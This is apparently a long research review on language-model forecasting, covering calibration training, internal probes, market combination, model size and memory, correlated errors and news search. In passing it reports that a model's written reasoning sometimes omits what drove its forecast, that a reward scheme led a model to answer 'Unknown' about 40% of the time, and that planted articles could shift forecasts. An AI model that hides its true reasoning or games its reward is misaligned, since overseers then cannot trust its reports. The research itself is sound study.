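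Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, mostly on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They generated about 52,000 of these from news articles published up to April 2025 and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The model gives one answer and a probability, q, that the answer is right. It scores 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so higher is better and an answer with q = 0 scores 0.

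In a smaller experiment with 20,000 questions, training raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the average score from −0.009 to 0.086. Before training, the model scored worse than if it had reported zero confidence in every answer. A model that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence would score the square of that accuracy, which is 0.037 at 19.3% and 0.050 at 22.4%. The extra correct answers therefore account for only about 0.013 of the 0.095 improvement. The rest came from better confidence, and because 0.086 is well above 0.050, the trained model must have reported higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

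The model's behavior depended heavily on what Chandak and colleagues rewarded. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but left the model so overconfident that its score was negative. Rewarding only the score led it to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, since a correct but hesitant guess earned very little. Rewarding both cut these answers to about 4%. On 302 later questions, the final model had a better score than GPT-OSS-120B. It was also better calibrated on tests of facts and science unrelated to forecasting, which suggests that it had learned something general about when it is likely to be wrong. However, its probabilities for a question and its opposite were less consistent with each other than before.

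Even a small training set can improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model on about 2,100 questions and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, although its Brier score remained close to what it would get by always forecasting a probability of 0.5.

Nobody has yet shown that training corrects confidence better than a simple adjustment would. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two with the same model, data and computing budget. A Platt rule fitted to the 7,076 training questions might have removed most of GPT-OSS-120B's miscalibration with very little computation, but it could not have raised the AUC.

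### What a model represents but does not state

If overconfidence arises when a model puts its judgment into words, the model might already have a better-calibrated judgment internally. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for one with probes. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a model's answer is correct, using the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Probing doesn't change the model. The main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that was still overconfident after being trained for forecasting. The probes' estimates had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence. The same was true of two larger models, whose probes were trained on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions.

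A lower ECE doesn't by itself show that the model has a better forecast internally than the one it gives, because the probe was trained on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, and a Platt rule fitted to the same answers would also lower the ECE. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article that had influenced a forecast and asked the model again. In 23% of the cases where this made a large difference, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with the change in the probe's reading, but at only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. The internal numbers therefore contain information about the forecast that is missing from the written explanation.

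Using a probe requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to users of their leading models. Each model also needs its own probe, trained on questions with known answers.

### Combining a model with a market

A user who already has a forecast from a market or a crowd can correct a model's forecast by combining the two. Unlike recalibration, this adds outside information, so it can change how the questions rank. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology, using forecasts from five dates for each. The market scored 0.111 and their system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.126. A mixture with two-thirds of the weight on the market did better than either, scoring 0.106. On 76 easier ForecastBench questions, where the AIA Forecaster was already ahead of the market, mixing in the market price did not help.

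Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain how a worse forecaster can improve a better one. Let g be the market's probability and f the model's. The combined forecast is

g + λ(f − g)

where λ sets how far to move from the market towards the model. If the market says 70% that a central bank will cut rates, the model says 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ depends on whether the model's disagreements have pointed towards the market's errors:

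λ = −average of (f − g)(g − outcome) ÷ average of (f − g)²

If the market has tended to be too high when the model's forecast was lower, and too low when the model's forecast was higher, λ is positive and the model helps. If their disagreements were unrelated to the market's errors, λ is zero. The model's accuracy on its own is not enough to determine whether it helps.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this with four open models on 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and public data series. The models saw only the question, its resolution rules and the date. After recalibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts still lowered the forecasts' Brier score of about 0.076 by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%), or about 0.0025. The models made their forecasts after the events, so they may have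 recalled some outcomes, although their training cutoffs fell at least a month before each forecast date.

The models contributed more in markets with little trading and in small crowds, perhaps because the price in a busy market already reflects most of what a model could add. This fits Vaticinus Research's finding that leading models add almost nothing to a liquid market's price. Showing the models the outside forecast first cut the value of combining it with theirs by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, presumably because they moved towards it. Someone who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before mentioning the market price.

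The method needs resolved questions to learn from. Until 150 have resolved, Tiwari and colleagues use the outside forecast unchanged. After that, they estimate one set of weights from all the questions and another from each source's questions. A source's own weights count for half once 50 of its questions have resolved. A source with no resolved questions gets the general weights, which may not suit it.

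## Whether larger and newer models forecast better from memory

Recalibration and market prices can improve a forecast without adding to what the model knows. Models learn most of what they know in training, and larger and newer models should know more. The simplest way to measure how much this knowledge helps is to give a model only the question and no search results.

### Six models and a bare question

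Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and four versions of Claude. The scores below are for markets that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. A forecaster who gave the base rate for every one of these markets would have scored about 0.216.

| Model | Stated or estimated training cutoff | Brier score | Gain on the base rate |
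|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.028 |

Size clearly helped Qwen, whose larger model scored 0.024 lower than the smaller one on the same questions (95% interval 0.014 to 0.035). Among the Claude models, newer versions were no better. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, which could easily be chance, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 (0.001 to 0.017). The more expensive Opus models also didn't clearly beat the Sonnet models of the same generation. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the Claude results compare versions and price tiers, not sizes.

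The decline from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that newer models are worse. Its interval only just excludes zero, and the comparison was one of five. About half of the decline came from 98 questions on politics and geopolitics. On the 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

The Sonnet comparison is more informative because Sonnet 4.6's training data may have included the outcomes of 480 markets that resolved after Sonnet 4.5's cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than Sonnet 4.5. Many of the markets were about sports results, cryptocurrency prices or the weather, and a model may not retain such details even if they appear in its training data.

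Li and colleagues gave the models no background or resolution rules, so a model could lose points by misunderstanding what would count as a Yes. They also tested models from only two developers, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested more recent models on 144 markets from September 2026. Without search results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.258, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.260, Claude Sonnet 5 0.279 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.300. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the markets had settled, scored 0.266. All five did worse than a forecaster who always says 0.5.

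These markets were harder than Li and colleagues' because Tao and colleagues left out any that traders priced below 10% or above 90%. Even the markets' opening prices scored no better than 0.215. But difficulty alone can't push a score above 0.25, the maximum value of the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula. Gemini scored 0.300, so its miscalibration was at least 0.05, equivalent to stated probabilities that miss the observed frequencies by 22 percentage points. Gemini therefore lacked useful knowledge and didn't adjust its probabilities to reflect that. On a different set of questions, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested without search did a little better than always saying 0.5.

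### Size within one family

Li and colleagues don't report calibration and discrimination separately for the two Qwen models, but the models' scores limit the possible values of both. With uncertainty at 0.216, Murphy's formula implies that miscalibration exceeded discrimination by 0.018 for the 7B model, and that discrimination exceeded miscalibration by 0.006 for the 32B model. The 7B model would have closed three-quarters of the gap between their scores by giving the base rate for every question. Better calibration could therefore explain most of the gain from size, though the scores don't show that it did.

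Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, measured accuracy and confidence separately. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey, health and employment data, so the exact figures were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

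Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, compared with about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Haiku's, so Opus was better calibrated but still far too confident. Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, while Opus answered nearly all of them. If Haiku skipped the harder ones, the real difference was even larger. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash overall, but not when both ran at high reasoning effort. Capability mattered more than effort, which did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration across the reasoning models.

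These questions were about existing facts, so a model that knows more should answer them better. But the models were biased where they knew little. On questions from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

Size helped less when the prompt contained most of the relevant information. *Change My View?* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict whether someone in an online discussion would acknowledge that another person had changed their mind. The 70B model scored 0.312 and the 8B model 0.282, where lower is better. After a correction fitted to a small amount of data, the 70B model scored 0.238 and the 8B model 0.236. The larger model's probabilities needed more correction, and the corrected scores are not evidence that it understood the discussions better. Both corrected scores were slightly worse than the score of the study's reference forecast.

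In the simulated epidemics of Merrill and colleagues, the prompt also supplied the data. On the longest forecasts, the 405B version of Llama 3.1 had a typical error about 22 times that of the 70B version, even before either was trained as an assistant. On series that grew in a straight line, the 405B version's error was slightly smaller than the 70B version's.

Larger models did better on market questions and population statistics, where they had to recall the facts, but not in these two tests, where the prompt contained them. This fits the idea that larger models forecast better mainly because they remember more. But the studies cover only a few model families and very different tasks, so other explanations are possible.

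### Remembering similar events wrongly

Knowing more about the past might not help a model forecast if some of what it knows is wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) examined how a model's memory of past events relates to its errors on similar questions. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1,300 Polymarket markets that closed in 2023 and 2024. Each model gave a probability, reported whether it remembered the event and, if so, gave the outcome and supporting details.

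The researchers sorted these answers into four groups. Some recalled the wrong outcome, and some recalled nothing. Others had the right outcome with errors in the details, as when a model knew that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but gave the wrong date for the ceremony. The rest were right throughout. For each market, the researchers then found the ten most similar past markets by comparing their wording, excluding any about the same event, and worked out what share of the ten fell into each group. They fitted this equation:

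squared error = model effect + market effect + 0.200 × share wrong + 0.066 × share missing + 0.015 × share fully right + remainder

The model effect accounts for how good a model is overall, and the market effect for how hard a market is for every model. The memory coefficients therefore show whether a model does worse than other models on a market when it has misremembered similar ones. Each coefficient is relative to partly right memories, which have the right outcome but wrong details. If one of the ten similar memories is wrong instead of partly right, the predicted squared error is 0.020 higher. If it is missing instead, the predicted error is 0.007 higher.

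Wrong memories predicted worse forecasts about three times as strongly as missing ones, but this ratio is imprecise because the coefficients' 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.09 to 0.31 for wrong memories and from just above zero to 0.13 for missing ones. The coefficient for fully right memories was indistinguishable from zero.

The markets in the main analysis had resolved before the models' training cutoffs, and the probabilities came from the same prompt that told models to use their memories, so the "forecasts" were not really forecasts. The breakdown by type of memory also uses squared errors, which require known outcomes. Poor training data on television awards might cause a model to misremember both last year's winner and this year's. The equation would then link the two errors even if neither caused the other.

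Bhaskara and colleagues also tested markets that were still open, closing from September 2026 onwards. These had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far each model's probability was from the market price. Models with better memories of similar events gave probabilities slightly closer to the price (p = 0.008). The relationship disappeared when the researchers compared markets within a topic instead of models on the same market, and it was not significant on a logarithmic measure. Closeness to the price is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because a model that knows something traders don't can be more accurate but further from the price.

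Some checks support a link between memory and forecasting error on closely related subjects, because the link did not appear when the similar markets were replaced with random, dissimilar or off-topic ones. But the study only observed memories that the models already had, and Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in training data could explain both the bad memories and the bad forecasts. To establish cause, researchers would have to change the memories. For example, they could train copies of one model on correct or incorrect accounts of randomly chosen past events, then compare the copies' forecasts of new events.

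### After the training cutoff

A model's apparent forecasting skill can fall sharply at its training cutoff because the model can no longer recall the answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to ignore what they knew about events before their cutoffs. Their scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.11 on those events and 0.24 on later ones. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were not much harder.

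Li and colleagues found no such drop for the Claude models, probably because many of the markets in the study were too obscure for the models to remember. The results for heavily traded markets, which usually concern better-known events, fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.026 better on the most heavily traded third of markets than on the least traded third before the cutoff, but 0.019 worse after it.

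Recall can also help with events that were under way at the cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) removed questions whose events had begun before a model's cutoff, even if they ended later. Accuracy without search fell after this filtering, by 7.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10.6 for V4 Pro. The size of the drop is uncertain because the filter removed 52 of DeepSeek's 120 questions. Paleka and colleagues also show that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, which adds to the uncertainty.

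There is less evidence on how forecasts change as more time passes after the training cutoff. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened between May and August 2025, but their models could read news articles, so the decline can't be attributed to outdated training knowledge alone. When Li and colleagues excluded markets that resolved soon after the cutoff, trying gaps of up to 360 days, the score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. This suggests that forecasts worsen little within a year, but changing the gap also changed the mix of questions.

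A much longer gap does appear to matter. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, and reports how improbable short descriptions of later events were under the model. Their improbability rose after the cutoff, especially for events from the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of this could reflect changes in vocabulary, and the model was not giving probabilities for particular outcomes.

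These results make newer models hard to compare fairly with older ones. On the same questions, a newer model has more recent knowledge, which may include some of the answers. This advantage makes the lack of improvement among the Claude models more striking. That lack of improvement also seems inconsistent with the steady gains on ForecastBench, which may come more from using the information in a question, including market prices, than from remembering more.

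### Errors that models share

If models learn from much the same text, asking several of them may add little. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, even though the models came from three companies. All three overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models could have remembered some of the answers, but the correlation was still 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed likely.

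Li and colleagues found that models' errors were more strongly correlated on events the models could not have remembered. The correlation between their squared errors rose from 0.42 on markets before the cutoff to 0.62 on later ones. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share false beliefs. Two forecasters who say 0.3 for every question will make identical errors, which gives a correlation of 1, because they face the same outcomes. Li and colleagues suggest that their models shared a habit of hedging towards the base rate. Spiro contrasts the figure of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the figures for people come from other research on different questions.

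The practical cost of shared errors is that extra forecasts add less information. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth about as much as this number of independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among copies of a model trained on human preferences. At that correlation, either ten or 40 copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, because the number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.43. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

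Begin and colleagues traced much of the problem to preference training. In models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose training was otherwise the same, adding it raised the correlation by 0.24 to 0.46. Mixing different models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. At 0.40, ten forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones.

More capable models may behave even more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared 21 pairs of models in simulated financial markets and found that the models in more capable pairs departed more similarly from what an asset's underlying value justified. Averaging any number of these models would still have left about half of a single model's error variance. The pairs came from only seven models, though, so a few similar ones could have produced much of the pattern.

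Similar forecasts also limited the benefit of averaging in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), where seven models predicted 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and combining them improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations on Metaculus questions used accurate models that disagreed with one another. xAI's Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like the others'.

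### Discrimination, confidence or both

Li and colleagues report calibration and discrimination terms for Claude Opus before and after the cutoff. These terms show how one kind of model forecasts when its training data may contain the answers, but they don't show the effect of model size.

| Markets | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
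| After the cutoff | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Opus was better at telling Yes from No on events it could have read about, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. The better discrimination improved its score by 0.014, and the worse calibration cancelled 0.011 of that gain. Tsai's football predictors similarly picked more winners while becoming more overconfident. Opus's intervals before and after the cutoff overlap, however, and the questions were different. It scored better overall after the cutoff because those questions had lower uncertainty.

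Bhaskara and colleagues' results suggest that a better memory doesn't have to harm calibration. On the markets from 2023 and 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 had a miscalibration of 0.010, compared with 0.024 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus also had better discrimination, at about 0.12 compared with 0.09 for Sonnet. These discrimination figures are calculated from the other terms in Murphy's formula, because the ones in the paper's table don't fit it. However, both comparisons mostly tested how well the models remembered outcomes.

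The evidence suggests that knowledge from training can raise both discrimination and confidence, and that the added confidence is justified only when that knowledge is accurate and relevant. A model with partial knowledge of an event may discriminate better than one with none, yet still be overconfident. Larger models seem to forecast better from memory up to a point, but among recent Claude models, newer versions have not reliably forecast better than older ones. None of these studies reports calibration and discrimination for several sizes of one model on events after its cutoff, which would be the most direct test of whether size improves judgment or only confidence.

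## Whether looking up news improves forecasts

Without search, a language model has no information about events after its training cutoff. Search can provide it, but also returns rumours, outdated predictions and many versions of the same story. The experiments on people suggest that extra information helps when it bears on the answer, and otherwise mostly raises confidence. A model with a search tool therefore has to find relevant facts and adjust its forecast by the right amount for each one.

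### Eight models with and without search

The most thorough recent test is FABench, the October 2026 backtest by Wang and colleagues. It has 287 yes-or-no questions to be forecast as of 1 July 2026, on nine subjects from company earnings to the weather, and 62% of them resolved Yes. Eight models forecast first without search, then with an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles saved before that date, then with live web search, and finally with both. Another model, which was not shown the questions or answers, withheld web pages that seemed to contain later information. The search tools also blocked prediction-market sites so that the models could not look up market prices.

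| Model | Brier Index without search | With both sources | Gain | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51.39 | 57.23 | 5.84 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.78 | 58.02 | 4.24 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.33 | 58.42 | 4.09 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.51 | 57.60 | 4.09 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.15 | 56.18 | 3.03 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.04 | 57.48 | 2.44 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.36 | 54.69 | 2.33 | 4.0 |
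| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.31 | 51.78 | 1.47 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model's score. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score, for example, fell from 0.209 to 0.173. Leakage can explain little of this, because about four-fifths of the average gain came from the archive alone, which held nothing from after 1 July. But always forecasting the base rate of 62% would have scored 51.5, and the weakest model barely beat that even with search.

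Search also lowered the calibration error (ECE) of seven of the eight models. If extra information mainly inflated confidence, we would expect ECE to rise. It rose only for Qwen3.6-35B, from 0.125 to 0.139, while that model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.233. The model almost certainly became better at telling Yes from No, but worse calibration offset part of that gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested, without search, two models that their developers had trained to give calibrated probabilities, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux 27B. The models scored 49.0 and 50.5, close to what a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Good calibration can't make up for a lack of information about the individual questions. The test doesn't show how well these models would use news if they had it.

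Models that read more pages gained more from search (rank correlation 0.83), while their accuracy without search had little relation to the gain (0.24). With only eight models, the link between pages read and gain could reflect some other difference between them. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the first few facts matter most. It opened 0.4 pages per question and gained 3.2 points with only the archive, and it opened 4.3 pages and gained 4.1 points with both sources. Each search result showed up to 500 characters of text, which may often have been enough without opening the page.

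Wang and colleagues could not distinguish any model's score with both sources, the archive and the web, from its score with either alone. When they compared each model's three forecasts for the same question, the one based on both sources was the best in 32% of cases and the worst in 32%, about what would be expected if the model had simply forecast a third time. The models were not picking out the better source. For six of the eight models, averaging the archive forecast and the web forecast did at least as well as letting the model read both sources together.

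The benefit was also less consistent in an earlier run of FABench, which asked questions as of 1 March 2026. On 232 questions, access to the archive lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's index from 54.1 to 52.6 and Qwen3.6-Flash's from 49.2 to 48.8, but raised a third model's by half a point. These models could make at most 20 searches and page reads per question, compared with 100 in the July test, which may partly explain the difference in results.

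Search closed most of the gap with prediction markets. On the 54 July questions that matched a Polymarket contract, every model without search trailed the market price by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Much of the market's advantage over models working from memory therefore seems to have come from public information that the models could look up, although 54 questions are too few to rank the models against the market.

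### Questions that search corrected and questions it spoiled

Search improved forecasts on average, but it made some much better and others much worse. Wang and colleagues identified the questions on which the models' average Brier score was above 0.25, which is worse than forecasting 0.5 every time. Search lowered the score to 0.25 or below on 41 questions and raised it above 0.25 on 11 others. On another 76, about a quarter of the total, the score was above 0.25 with or without search, and on 28 of these no model beat a forecast of 0.5.

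In one example, search improved eight models' forecasts of whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave another hold a probability of 60% to 83%. With search, they found news reports that the rate-setting committee had split, the governor had hinted at a change and inflation was accelerating. All eight models lowered their probability to 30% or below, and the bank raised its rate.

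Web search made four models' forecasts worse on another question, which asked whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Every model put the chance at 40% or less with only the archive, but four put it between 50% and 75% with only web search. Two of those four gave more weight to a launch window relayed on social media than to a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The spacecraft did not launch by the deadline.

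Sometimes the published consensus is wrong. The models gave a probability of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Models that found some of the lower forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes. More searching would not have fixed this, and neither would averaging several models, since they had all read much the same coverage.

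A model can also apply a correct fact to the wrong case. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models found that a gold coin would take months to produce and assumed that any Trump coin would take as long. Searching lowered every model's probability of a release, but the Mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track.

These cases show how errors arise, but not how common each kind is. Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions, in an earlier run of the same test. Seven of the 11 spoiled questions were about finance, so the rocket launch example isn't typical.

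The effect of search varied by subject. With both sources, the models gained an average of 6.3 points on technology and 4.3 on finance, where company announcements and official data often determine the answer. On geopolitics they lost 0.7 points, or 2.3 with the archive alone, and Kimi K3 lost 4.8 even with both sources. The 15 geopolitical questions are too few to establish that search does harm there, but Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that coverage before such events consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. This fits Heuer's view that extra data help intelligence analysts less with political judgments than with military ones.

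### When news pushes forecasts too high

News can make small models' forecasts much worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested two open models on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which only 15% resolved Yes. Their system followed Halawi and colleagues' design and used news articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before each question's date.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
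|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B without news | 33% | 0.707 | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with news | 49% | 0.722 | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with news and a cautious prompt | 39% | 0.744 | 0.242 | 0.184 |
| Hermes 3 8B without news | 42% | 0.719 | 0.270 | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B with news | 48% | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.226 |

With news, both models ranked the questions slightly better (their AUC rose), but their Brier scores got worse. Only about 75 of the questions resolved Yes, so the small gains in AUC could be due to chance, but the damage to calibration is much too large to be. Qwen's average forecast rose to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Always forecasting 15% would have given a Brier score of 0.127, better than every version of both models. Market prices scored 0.074.

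A Brier score includes the squared gap between the average forecast and the share of Yes outcomes. News raised this term for Qwen from (0.33 − 0.15)², or 0.032, to (0.49 − 0.15)², or 0.116. The increase, 0.083 when calculated from unrounded figures, is about nine-tenths of the 0.091 by which Qwen's Brier score worsened. Most of the harm therefore came from a general shift towards Yes, which recalibration could reverse.

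The average forecast of 49% was much too high for these questions. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, in which individual forecasts are too extreme, because an average can't show how extreme they were. A likely cause is that journalists write many articles about events that might happen, such as a merger or ceasefire, and few about their continued absence. Consistent with this, Qwen's average forecast was 20% when the system supplied no articles and 46% when it supplied three to five.

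The cautious prompt included instructions to use base rates and discount speculation, and the system also gave Qwen fewer, more relevant articles. Together, these changes recovered most of the loss, but the Brier score was still worse than with no news. Lu and Zhang also found that people could change such forecasts by planting articles.

FABench's results differ partly because its models are far stronger and partly because of its mix of questions. Since 62% of those questions resolved Yes, a general push towards Yes could have produced some of the gains without any understanding of the news. That push probably doesn't explain all of them. Wang and colleagues also tested three models on 300 Polymarket questions asked as of March 2026, and the archive still raised their scores by 0.5 to 2.3 points, although only 22% of the questions resolved Yes.

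### Counting the same evidence more than once

Repetition is one reason a forecast may rise too far. Suppose an event has a 15% chance, so the odds are 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18. A news report then appears that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the report doubles the odds to about 0.35, a probability of about 26%.

Now suppose five outlets carry the same report. If four of them copied the first, they add no new evidence and the forecast should stay at 26%. A model that treats the five as independent doubles the odds with each copy, raising its forecast from 26% to 41%, 59%, 74% and 85%. That final figure would be right if the reports were independent. If the real chance is 26%, forecasting 85% instead adds 0.35 to the expected Brier score, more than the total of 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

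The best current models can avoid this mistake if they know how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models an artificial problem with a known right answer. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. They varied how strongly a source's reports depended on one another, from independent errors to exact repetition, and described the dependence in the prompt. At two intermediate levels, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly those weights.

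Two cheaper models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical reports as about 2.9 independent ones. Starting from 50%, that would raise its forecast to about 86%, when the right answer was 65%. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error at the intermediate levels, counting three agreeing reports as less than one. Both ran with reasoning turned off, while the two stronger models could reason briefly, so we can't tell whether capability or reasoning made the difference.

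When a source's reports had separate errors, telling Opus and Sol to count each source only once made them discard real evidence and moved their answers further from the right one. The same instruction helped Haiku only when the reports depended strongly on one another.

A news search rarely comes with such an explanation, so the model has to work out that several articles rely on one agency report or one anonymous official. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged whether a claim was true after reading one or more copies of a news report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 86% after five copies. But when told in a note that three copies came from a single source, it rejected every claim, apparently taking the note as a warning. Two small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. It is therefore unsafe to assume that every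 model treats each repetition as further evidence.

Another explanation for inflated forecasts is that models give too little weight to their prior beliefs. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how a model's initial view of an answer affects its final view after an outside source suggests an answer. On arithmetic problems, the initial view carried only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it. In the example above, giving the 15% prior a weight of 0.4 would raise its odds from 0.18 to 0.50. A single report that doubles the odds would then raise the forecast to 50%, even without double counting.

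That is close to Qwen's average of 49% in Lu and Zhang's test, but the match may be a coincidence, since Kawada and Kellis did not study forecasting. They also found that repeated messages add less than the effect of one message would predict, which suggests that models partly discount repetition. Removing duplicate articles would help with double counting, while a model that neglects its prior needs to be reminded of the base rate.

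One possible remedy is to have the model consider each article separately. Lu and Zhang asked Qwen for one forecast from each article alone and one from no articles, then took the median. This improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask a model how strongly each article supports each outcome and where its information came from. Their system keeps one article from each original source and combines the evidence with a separately estimated prior by Bayes' rule. On most measures of accuracy and calibration, this beat asking for a single overall forecast from the same articles. It still depends on the model recognising when two articles share a source.

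### Recent headlines, rumours and changed meanings

Some news misleads a model even when it appears only once. Karkar and Chopra's *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2026, first posted in November 2025) gave four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. The models answered first with no outside information, then with up to ten news excerpts from before each question's date. Averaged over all subjects, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.0% with the news, but the other three models' accuracy fell. DeepSeek-R1's fell the most, from 62.7% to 58.7%.

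The effect of news varied by subject. All four models did better on finance with news, and GPT-4.1 improved from 40% to 68%. On entertainment, three of the four did worse, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40%. With only 25 questions in a subject, each question is worth four percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

Karkar and Chopra describe cases in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model answered no, on the grounds that the index was having trouble passing 6,000 and only a few trading days remained. Given recent headlines about record highs and analysts' higher targets, the model predicted yes. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, because the model gave the latest headlines more weight than the longer history.

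In another case, a model mistook a rumour for a decision. It was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not be above 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that described such an increase as likely, it predicted with 65% confidence that they would be. The question required the tariff to be in force by the deadline, but the headlines reported only that it might take effect.

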